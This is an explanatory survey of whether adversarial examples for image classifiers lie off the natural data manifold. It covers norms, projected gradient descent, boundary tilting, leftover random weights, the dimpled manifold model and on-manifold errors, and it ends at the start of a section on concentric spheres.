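# Whether adversarial examples lie off the natural data manifold

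## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and what "off the manifold" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier mislabels it, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in deep neural networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and no strong universal defence. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) leaves open whether the vulnerability originates in high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real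 data or the networks.

A long-standing geometric explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and that the adversarial alteration pushes an image off that part into a region where no training example constrained the classifier. Whether this is right depends heavily on what "off" means.

### Classifiers, perturbations and the search for them

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. A 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. An attacker tries to find a small perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong for a correctly classified x.

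Two norms are commonly used to measure whether δ is "small". *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, which stays low when many pixels change a little and rises when a few change a lot. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Shifting every coordinate of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255, a standard limit for such images, gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 instead lowers the L2 norm to 1 but makes the L∞ norm 32 times larger. Neither norm measures what people see, so a size limit is only a proxy for the requirement that the true label stay the same.

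The most familiar example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet recognised as a panda and changed each coordinate by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The changed picture still looks like a panda to people, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

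They found that perturbation in one step. The standard search now takes many and goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD); Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It starts at a random point within the size limit ε of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each coordinate, the direction that raises the loss. Every coordinate then moves a small distance α in that direction. Any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed one, and the cycle repeats:

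x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the true label, and Π maps the result back into the allowed set. Adversarial training runs this attack during training to search for the δ that maximizes the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 reaches 71%, so the problem is smaller but not solved.

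PGD has no term that keeps the image natural. It may use all 3,072 directions.

### The manifold hypothesis

Most settings of those 3,072 numbers do not form a recognisable image. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that, for images of faces, random coordinates typically give unrecognisable noise and only a small subset of the space holds valid images. The manifold hypothesis describes the shape of that subset. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) states it as the hypothesis that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold, which can be pictured as a smooth, curved surface running through the larger space. The low dimension typically comes from physical constraints. For example, photographs of one object vary with the lighting and the camera's position, and those few quantities determine all the pixels.

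*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) gives the example of rotating an image of a handwritten 8 through 90 degrees. Pixels change all over the image, but the angle alone determines it, so the rotated images trace out a curve. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the whole space, 784 for a 28 × 28 image. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold, here 1. Their difference, 783, is the codimension. For a class of small natural photographs, Salvatore and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension at about 20 in an ambient space of 3,072 dimensions, which leaves a codimension of about 3,050.

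At any point on the manifold, tangent directions run along it and normal directions are perpendicular to it. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, writes this split as ℝⁿ = TₓM ⊕ NₓM, where M is the manifold, TₓM is its tangent space at x and NₓM is its normal space. Every perturbation therefore splits uniquely into a tangent part and a normal part, δ = δ_T + δ_N, whose squared lengths add up to the squared length of δ. Turning the 8 by one degree is very nearly a tangent move, while *DRIFT* describes pixelation and strong defocus blur as mostly normal. The split is exact only at the point itself. Because the manifold curves, even a straight step in a tangent direction leaves it, by a distance that grows with the square of the step's length.

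The manifold picture is an idealisation. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* remarks that machine-learning writers often abuse the word "manifold", and that nothing guarantees the mathematical properties it implies. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue for several separate manifolds of different dimensions. Any handwritten 2 can be deformed into any other through images that are all 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 means passing through images that are neither. They tested the idea with generative networks, which turn random noise into images. Such a network is continuous, so it cannot produce disconnected pieces from connected noise. If the data are in pieces, a separate network for each class should therefore do better with the same total amount of computation, and on most of the datasets it did. Their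 estimates of intrinsic dimension also varied from class to class. This makes "off the manifold" ambiguous for adversarial examples, since an altered panda might leave only the manifold of pandas, or the manifolds of all classes at once.

The exact manifold of natural photographs is also unknown. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses corrupt images differently and that compression leaves its own traces. Natural photographs include such flaws, so it is extremely hard to decide whether a given image is on or off the manifold.

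### From rare pockets to the off-manifold hypothesis

People fooled trained classifiers well before deep learning. Serban and colleagues date the first publication to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by rewording it. Two groups independently showed in 2013 that tiny perturbations fool even the best deep networks, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen label, and got the network AlexNet to classify a range of unrelated pictures as "ostrich".

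Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples might lie in low-probability "pockets", so rare that a random test image never falls into one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier for the sign of a number. It answers "positive" for positive irrationals and negative rationals, and "negative" for all other numbers. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier is correct on random tests, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin added that the analogy does not explain why a neural network would learn anything so strange.

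Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked one of them. Perturbations of a fixed size also fooled the other network 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size did so 2.7% of the time. That would be hard to explain if the pockets were accidents of one training run.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, rather than too irregular. Take a linear score w·x, where w is a list of n weights with average magnitude m. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ limit ε, the attacker can change the score most by setting each coordinate of δ to ε times the sign of its weight, which moves the score by εmn. This effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed. With 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 96 times the average weight. If the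 weights were equal in size, random signs would largely cancel and move it by only about 1.7 times that weight. The account also explains why different networks share errors, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

Tanay and Griffin found the linearity argument unconvincing. The original score w·x also grows with n, so the ratio between signal and disturbance does not change. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier were no less visible than before. They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Linearity alone therefore cannot explain adversarial examples. In their account, adversarial examples depend on the position of the boundary between the classes. Data fill only a submanifold of the image space, the boundary extends beyond it, and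 a boundary that separates the data perfectly may still tilt until it lies close to them.

That idea is close to the off-manifold hypothesis, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already partly stated when they wrote that correct classifications occur "only on a thin manifold where x occurs in the data". When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98% of cases. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) lists the off-manifold hypothesis among existing explanations and opposes it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call it widely accepted. Four years later, Kindermans and Staats, who refer to it as "the off manifold hypothesis", thought it had received remarkably little attention.

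The idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold has motivated several defences. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) describes a detector that works on hidden states, the vectors of values that inputs produce at one layer of a network. It estimates how densely training examples of the predicted class surround the new input's state in the last hidden layer. A low density suggests that the input is adversarial. Other defences push inputs back towards the natural data before classifying them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several of these within months, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

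Stutz and colleagues also distinguished regular adversarial examples from on-manifold ones. The search for a regular adversarial example covers all input directions within a size limit. The search for an on-manifold example is confined to the data manifold, or an approximation of it, and the result counts only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution.

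### A two-dimensional example

Suppose all natural data lie on the line x₂ = 0 in the plane, and the true label is the sign of x₁. A classifier returns the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. On the line the second term is zero, so the classifier labels every natural input correctly.

The point (1, 0) has a score of 1. Moving it along the data line changes its predicted class only past the origin, one unit away, where the true label changes too, so this classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples. Moving it perpendicular to the line reaches the boundary in a tenth of that distance. The score is 0 at (1, −0.1), and the answer is wrong at (1, −0.11). The boundary runs close to the data line because the two meet at an angle of less than six degrees, as in Tanay and Griffin's picture.

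An attacker who can move in both directions does very slightly better. The shortest path to the boundary has length 1/√101, or about 0.0995, with components of 0.0099 along the line and 0.0990 across it. The component across the line produces about 99% of the required drop of 1 in the score.

The data do not determine the coefficient 10, because any c in x₁ + c·x₂ gives the same answers on the line. The gradient of the loss with respect to c is proportional to x₂, which is zero for every training point, so gradient training leaves c at its initial value. If c had started at 0, the nearest error would be one unit away. A penalty on large weights would shrink c, and in Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, strong penalties of this kind suppressed the worst adversarial examples.

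The example assumes that (1, −0.11) has a true label, though no natural input lies there. For photographs, human viewers supply that label. The two-dimensional picture is also misleading in one respect, as Tanay and Griffin warn of their own drawing, because a random push of modest length would often cross the boundary in a plane. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation typically puts only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction, so it must be about 55 times longer than a well-aimed one to have the same effect. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, in which perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

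### Three meanings of "off"

On the strictest reading, a point is off the manifold if its distance to the nearest point of the manifold is greater than zero. Stutz and colleagues measure this distance by projecting the perturbed image onto the manifold. A manifold of lower dimension than the space around it has zero volume, so a point chosen at random from that space has zero probability of lying on it. If a small photograph has 20 tangent directions out of 3,072, a random perturbation has on average more than 99% of its squared length in normal directions. By this definition, almost any alteration leaves the manifold, even the addition of a faint speck of dust. The claim that "regular adversarial examples are off the manifold" is then true on every theory in the dispute, so it doesn't help decide between them.

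If "off the manifold" means having low probability density, it is a matter of degree. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a generative model that assigns a probability to any image, then used it to rank each new input among the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the input, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1); with 50,000 training images and T = 499, that is about 0.01. Low density does not imply distance from the manifold, because a rare but genuine photograph can have low density while lying exactly on it. If natural data never left the manifold, the density would be zero everywhere else and this reading would be equivalent to the strict one. The two differ because real data, and models of them, spread some probability around the manifold.

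That spread suggests the most demanding meaning of "off the manifold", which is farther from the manifold than natural inputs are. If the data in the plane scatter in x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01, the adversarial displacement of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, farther than any natural point would plausibly go. With a scatter of 0.1, the displacement is one standard deviation, which is ordinary. But the classifier then also gets about 16% of the natural points at x₁ = 1 wrong, and training would have tended to reduce the coefficient to avoid those errors.

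This link fails in high dimensions. If natural images scatter around the manifold with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,050 normal directions, an image's total distance from the manifold is typically about 0.55. An attack that adds 0.1 in one of those directions raises the total to about 0.56, a difference that the ordinary variation between images would mostly hide. Someone who knew which direction to measure would see a displacement of ten standard deviations.

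### Location, cause and detectability

"Adversarial examples are off the manifold" can therefore assert three things, which call for different evidence.

The location claim is that the perturbed point lies off the manifold. This is trivially true if any distance from the manifold counts, so a useful test has to compare how far adversarial perturbations and random ones of the same size move points off it.

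According to the cause claim, the normal component of the perturbation produces the error. One can test this by removing that component and checking whether the error remains. In the plane, the shortest perturbation without its normal component ends at (0.99, 0), which the classifier classifies correctly.

The detectability claim is that adversarial examples are displaced from the data manifold by more than natural inputs scatter around it, where the natural inputs used for comparison are new to the detector.

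Adversarial examples can lie off the manifold without that being the cause of the model's errors. Song and colleagues found that random perturbations also push images out of the training distribution but reduce accuracy far less, so being outside the distribution is not sufficient for an error. Leaving the manifold can also cause an error without being detectable, as in the case of the 3,050 normal directions. Conversely, a perturbation might have a large, easily detected normal component that has nothing to do with the error.

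The main views disagree on these claims. Those who hold that adversarial examples leave the manifold claim both that the examples lie off it and that this causes the errors. *Adversarial Spheres* disputes the cause claim because it found errors even when the search stayed on the data manifold. It attributes them to high-dimensional geometry combined with a small rate of ordinary mistakes. Another view is that networks respond to patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot perceive, which would put the cause in the data wherever the perturbed point lies. None of these positions entails detectability, which a distance-based detector requires.

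## The case that adversarial examples leave the manifold

Training evaluates a classifier only at the training examples. If those all lie on a thin manifold, the labels don't determine the classifier's behaviour off the manifold, just as they didn't determine the coefficient 10 in the two-dimensional example above. Proponents of the off-manifold hypothesis argue that the labels leave a classifier similarly unconstrained around every natural image, in thousands of directions. Its behaviour in those directions then depends on something other than the labels, perhaps its random weights before training or whichever off-manifold slopes made the labels easiest to fit.

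The same freedom exists when the manifold is curved. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 for any smooth manifold of positive codimension. Suppose we assign a slope in the normal directions to every point of the manifold, and the assignment is the gradient of some function. Then there is a function r that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has exactly those slopes in the normal directions. Adding r to a classifier's score can therefore make the score arbitrarily steep in the normal directions without changing it on any natural input.

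This proves only that such classifiers exist. *How to track your tangent space* also points out that limited capacity and regularisation (pressure towards simpler or smaller weights) constrain the normal slopes of trained networks. The hypothesis must therefore explain why ordinary training would produce steep slopes off the manifold.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked out the linear case. Take two classes of images with mean images i and j. The simplest linear classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearer mean, and its weight vector b points from one mean to the other. Let c be the weight vector, of length 1, of some other linear classifier. The mirror image m(x) of an input x is its reflection through that classifier's boundary, which is also the nearest input with exactly the opposite score. They defined the strength of the adversarial examples as

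s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

If the mirror image of i lands on j, the attacker has to turn the average member of one class into the average member of the other, and the strength s is zero. If the mirror image lands right beside i, a tiny change is enough and s approaches 90 degrees. When the boundary passes midway between the class means i and j, s is the angle between c and b, called the deviation angle.

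Now tilt the boundary by rotating c towards some direction z that is perpendicular to b. If the data do not vary along z, the rotation multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no input changes class. Meanwhile the deviation angle can come as close to 90 degrees as one likes. If the data vary slightly along z, a few inputs change class. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ along z, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs:

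(1/π) · [ arctan(10⁻³ · tan 81°) − arctan(10⁻³ · tan 9°) ] ≈ 0.002.

If c starts in the plane of b and z, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the class means. So if the data have directions of little variation, an accurate linear classifier always has a similar one that is about as accurate but far more easily fooled by small perturbations.

To test whether training produces fragile classifiers, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the gap between classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation than that, the classifiers overfitted. Training error fell towards zero, test error rose, and the weight vector turned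 towards low-variance directions and began to look like random noise.

Tanay and Griffin found the same with artificial images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. After they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, a well-regularised classifier deviated by 3 degrees and an unregularised one by 87. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised classifier were barely visible and looked fine-grained and meaningless, like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though the classifier was linear. This led them to conjecture that deep networks suffer from a non-linear equivalent of tilting, caused by overfitting.

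One detail of the digit experiment does not fit the strict version of the hypothesis. The digits do not vary at all in about 145 of the 784 directions, and the support vector machines never tilted along any of these. Tilting along a direction helps to fit an awkward training example only if the examples differ in that direction, and support vector machines are trained to keep the weight vector short, so useless directions get no weight. The experiment therefore supports tilting towards directions in which natural data vary a little, but not towards those in which they do not vary at all. A network that starts from random weights is different, because it has weight in the directions without variation before training begins.

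### Weights that training never moves

Several groups had proved that networks with purely random weights have small adversarial perturbations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends these results to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A trained network is not random, so these proofs do not directly explain its errors. But Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed that under certain assumptions one part of a trained network stays random.

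They considered a network with d inputs and m hidden units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i, uᵢ is the weight leading out of it, and σ(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Before training, each coordinate of each wᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent then adjusts the wᵢ and leaves the uᵢ alone. The data lie in a flat subspace P through the origin, with dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ is the codimension.

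The proof starts from the gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ, which is uᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x, a multiple of the input x. Every training input lies in P, so every update to wᵢ does too. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. This holds for any labels and any number of examples or training steps.

The next step is to find how fast the score changes as an input x₀ in P moves off P. Only active units, those with wᵢ·x₀ ≥ 0, contribute to the gradient, and its component perpendicular to P is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over them. Since x₀ has no component outside P, the ŵᵢ do not affect which units are active. They did not affect training either, so they are still independent random vectors. If k units are active, each of the ℓ perpendicular coordinates of the sum has variance k/(md), so the squared length of the sum is typically about kℓ/(md).

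The last step is a standard estimate of how rarely a long random vector is much shorter than expected. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the squared length is at least half its typical value, so

‖Π∇N(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / 2md).

Here ∇N(x₀) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and Π keeps only its part perpendicular to P. The bound depends on the fraction of units that are active, k/m, and the fraction of directions that lead off the data, ℓ/d. It therefore relates fragility to codimension, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied in earlier theorems.

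Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If they held all of it, ℓ, the number of remaining directions, would be 3,072 − 216 = 2,856. With half the units active, the bound on the slope is √(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)), or about 0.48, and the typical value is about 0.68. At a constant slope of 0.48, moving the input by 2.1 would bring a score of 1 down to zero. By comparison, an image whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has length √3,072, or about 55.

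The scores stay low because the training loss, log(1 + e^(−yN)), flattens exponentially once an example is well on the correct side of the boundary. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the scores of the examples nearest the boundary grow no faster than a power of log d, while the length of an image grows like √d. The perturbation therefore becomes smaller relative to the image as the dimension d rises.

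### From a steep slope to a wrong answer

A steep slope at x₀ does not guarantee an error nearby, because units switch on and off as the input moves and the slope changes with them. Melamed and colleagues therefore also constructed a perturbation explicitly. For an input with a positive score it is

z = α ( Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0 ),

where α sets the length. For a unit with a negative outgoing weight, moving by z changes the incoming signal by α‖ŵᵢ‖², about αℓ/d, plus a sum of products with the other units' random vectors, which is only about α√(ℓm)/d in size. If ℓ is sufficiently larger than m, the first term dominates, and the signal into every such unit rises. By the same reasoning, the signal into every unit with a positive outgoing weight falls. The score can then only go down, and a large enough α turns it negative.

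The direction of z does not depend on x₀. A single direction works for every input in P with a positive score, and its opposite works for every input with a negative one. Only the required length differs from input to input, and it satisfies

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose outgoing weight has the opposite sign to the score.

The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which is very restrictive in practice. For CIFAR-10, where ℓ = 2,856, a network with eight hidden units just meets the requirement of 2,730, but nine units would require 3,181, more than the 3,072 dimensions of the entire image space. Even with eight units, if two are active and have the right sign, the guaranteed length is about 47 times the score, so for a score of 1 it is nearly the length of the image itself. The theorem is informative about very high dimensions rather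 than about networks for small photographs. Melamed and colleagues attribute the width condition to their method of proof, and the bound on the slope has no such condition.

Part of the argument holds without the two-layer assumption. In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input, so training does not change the part of that vector perpendicular to the data. In MNIST, for example, some pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example, so the first-layer weights from those pixels receive no gradient. The numerical bound does not extend to deeper networks, however, because training also changes the later layers, which can amplify or damp the leftover slope.

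This argument is harder to apply to convolutional networks. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights and is applied to thousands of patches from every training image. Patches of real photographs vary at least slightly in all 27 directions, so no component of the filter is exactly frozen.

Flatness is the assumption that matters most. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, in which case training examples near the second image move the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem. Real data also don't lie entirely within any low-dimensional subspace. In CIFAR-10, the 5% of variance outside the leading 216 directions is spread over 2,856 others, which on average have about 250 times less variance each. Training still changes the weights in those directions, but slowly, and the result is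 close to the tilting along low-variance directions that Tanay and Griffin described.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

If leftover weights cause the errors, shrinking them should make the network more robust. Melamed and colleagues proved that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the slope off the data is, with the same high probability, at most β√(2kℓ/m). With the standard choice, β = 1/√d, this upper bound is exactly twice the lower bound, or 0.96 in the CIFAR-10 calculation. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers the upper bound to at most 1/√d, or 0.018. Judging by the slope alone, an attacker would then have to move a typical input off the data by a distance comparable to the input's own length.

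L2 regularisation, which adds ½λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss, works more gradually. The labels don't affect ŵᵢ, so each training step of size η multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the bound on the slope is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value. At CIFAR-10's dimension, the bound must shrink by a factor of about 78 to match the guarantee from the small initialisation. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, that takes about 44,000 steps.

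Ordinary training can fall far short of this. The digit classifier in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* was trained for about 12,000 steps with a step size of 0.01 and a λ of 0.0001, which shrinks a weight from an always-black pixel by only about 1%. So the use of some regularisation in training is no evidence that a network's leftover weights are gone.

Melamed and colleagues tested how the scale of a network's initial weights affects adversarial attacks. They used two datasets in 784 dimensions: random points on a sphere that spans only 28 of them, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 directions. They trained three-layer networks, dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors, and attacked 200 points in each dataset with PGD. With smaller initial weights, the attack had to move points farther when it could move them freely or only off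 the subspace, but the scale made almost no difference when it could move them only within the subspace.

This is good evidence for the causal claim in these networks, because changing the starting weights affected only attacks that could move inputs off the data manifold. But the data was constructed to lie in a flat subspace. The experiment shows that weights left over from initialization cause errors where such a subspace exists, and photographs may not have one.

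The effect also appeared outside the conditions of the theorems. Melamed and colleagues trained two-layer and five-layer networks on seven points spaced along a line in the plane, this time adjusting every layer. With default settings, the boundary ran close to the line. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding L2 regularisation, moved the boundary much farther away, and in the five-layer network the boundary then crossed the line almost at right angles.

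### The dimpled manifold model

In the theorems, training does not change the slope in directions off the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel had earlier proposed, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, that training makes this slope steep because a steep slope is convenient.

They picture the image manifold as a flat sheet at half height in a cube, with training images of two classes scattered over it. According to the model, the classifier's boundary comes to lie almost along the sheet, with shallow depressions and bumps, called dimples, that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The vertical wall one might expect would have to wind between the clusters, and passing on one side of a cluster can make the next one harder to reach. The dimpled surface avoids this conflict because it can go under one cluster and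 over its neighbour.

Training would produce this surface in two phases. The initial boundary is random, and where it passes well above or below the sheet, it puts some images on the wrong side. Each correction pushes the boundary towards the sheet at those images. Shamir and colleagues call this phase "clinging" and compare it to hammering thin metal into shape. Once the boundary is close, further corrections bend it around individual clusters, which is the dimpling phase. If the score rises steeply in the vertical direction, gentle bends are enough to put every image on its correct side, but the steepness also means that there is a misclassified point a short distance above or below every image.

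"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" reports experiments on two- and three-dimensional inputs, where the decision boundary can be plotted. A two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units learned to classify points on a horizontal line in a square, and another network learned to classify points on a horizontal plane in a cube. In both, the boundary first moved to the data and then developed dimples. After 200 passes through the data, the gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the line or plane.

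The height of the sheet matters in these experiments, however. Every training point on the line or the plane has a vertical coordinate of 0.5 rather than 0. The gradient for a vertical weight is proportional to that coordinate, so training changes these weights, whereas in the theorems they stay fixed. The constant coordinate acts as an extra bias term, and each time training adjusts the bias, it also changes the vertical slope.

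Training could do far less of this in a flat model of CIFAR-10. Shifting a flat subspace away from the origin adds only one dimension to the space that its points span, so training could move the weights in just one of the 2,856 perpendicular directions, and the weights in the others would keep their initial values. Curvature, and the slight variation of real images in nearly every direction, would let training change the weights in more directions. The drawings show that training can build a steep slope off the data, but because they are three-dimensional, they cannot show how much of the slope in image space arises this way.

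Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, as it trained. The distance dropped quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated for many more without falling further. They interpret the drop as clinging and the plateau as dimpling. The distance was already quite small before training, which they attribute to the high dimension.

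The curve is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because it shows only the distance to the boundary, not the direction. A network that became more sensitive along the manifold could produce the same drop. The measurements of how much of a perturbation lies off the manifold are more direct evidence about the direction.

### What the model explains

In the model, perturbations are small because the boundary is just above or below the sheet, while the nearest natural image of another class is far away along it. In an example from Shamir and colleagues, the region across the boundary contains "pseudo-guacamole", inputs that the network labels guacamole but that look like the cat the attacker started from. Because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the sheet, the distance to it should be similar for many images, and Shamir and colleagues report that it is.

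Their explanation of why perturbations look like noise is also geometric. If the direction towards the nearest guacamole image is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), a random direction perpendicular to it has a first coordinate of zero, followed by thousands of tiny positive and negative values. Adding such a vector to a photograph looks like adding faint static and doesn't make it look more like guacamole. This fits the fact that random noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold. Conversely, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports for five image datasets that, in maps of which pixels influenced a prediction, the components tangent to the manifold tend to look meaningful to people.

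This explains why a perturbation need not resemble the target class, but an attacker's direction is far from random. Shamir and colleagues give a second reason for the noisy look, unrelated to the manifold. An attack under an L∞ limit changes every pixel by about the same amount, even where the gradient is negligible, so static becomes visible in the background. Under an L2 limit, the perturbation keeps the gradient's proportions and tends to follow the object's outline. Much of the noisy look of well-known pictures such as Goodfellow and colleagues' panda may therefore come from the choice of norm.

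On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples. Suppose the boundary is a distance ε from each image, and the attacker moves each image a further ε beyond it. The training set then fills a slab about 2ε thick instead of a thin sheet, and the boundary has to bend about 2ε farther around each cluster. That takes more training and sharper turns, and a sharp turn may miss a small cluster, which would explain why robust networks often lose accuracy on ordinary images. The two classes remain separated because the attacks push them in opposite vertical directions.

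The same reasoning explains why adversarial perturbations of robust networks often resemble the target class. Deeper dimples move the boundary farther away in directions off the manifold but leave its distance along the manifold about the same. The gradient then has a relatively larger component along the manifold, where changes look meaningful. In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples but leaves the boundary otherwise much the same. In the rival account, based on predictive patterns that people cannot perceive, the network instead learns to rely on different patterns.

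### Objections and replies

Salvatore and colleagues object that leaving the manifold "can't be the full explanation", because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it. The theory Salvatore and colleagues propose also predicts off-manifold examples, but is not limited to them. If the on-manifold examples are genuine, they refute the claim that every error comes from off-manifold behaviour. The objection has less force against the dimpled manifold model, which is meant to explain why the nearest errors are so near. Shamir and colleagues, who proposed that model, made adversarial examples of both kinds and hold that the off-manifold ones are much closer to the original image.

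Another objection is that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples. If high-dimensional geometry already puts a boundary close to most points, clinging may not be needed to explain them. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as related and cite the short initial distance to the boundary in their ResNet-50 experiment. They concede a good deal by citing it, since a boundary that is close before the first training step did not get there by clinging. The short initial distance fits the leftover-weight account better.

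They also treat the account based on imperceptible patterns as complementary to their own, and suggest that those patterns correspond to the directions off the manifold. They extend the dimpled manifold model to networks that learn from deliberately wrong labels, the main experimental support for that account. Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on video, disagreed with the model in a 74-minute review in June 2021. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead and released code for replicating the experiments.

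The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is the hardest fact for the off-manifold view to explain. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made against one network often fool another trained on different images. Leftover weights cannot account for this, because two networks with independent random initialisations have independent leftover weights, which in 2,856 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. A perturbation aimed at one network's leftover weights should therefore affect the other about as much as random noise would. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem their model leaves unsolved, and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which all the networks share, will help explain it.

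## The case that adversarial examples are errors on the manifold

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a revised version of *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) searched for errors without leaving the data manifold and found them. If adversarial examples exist because inputs leave the manifold, the search should have found none. They used artificial data because the test can't be run exactly on photographs, whose manifold is unknown. They also proved that a classifier's error rate on this artificial data limits how far its errors can be from a typical point.

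### Two concentric spheres

The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Half the points are on each sphere, spread evenly over its surface, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Together the two surfaces form the data manifold, which has a codimension of only 1. A point's distance from the centre determines both whether it is on the manifold and its true label.

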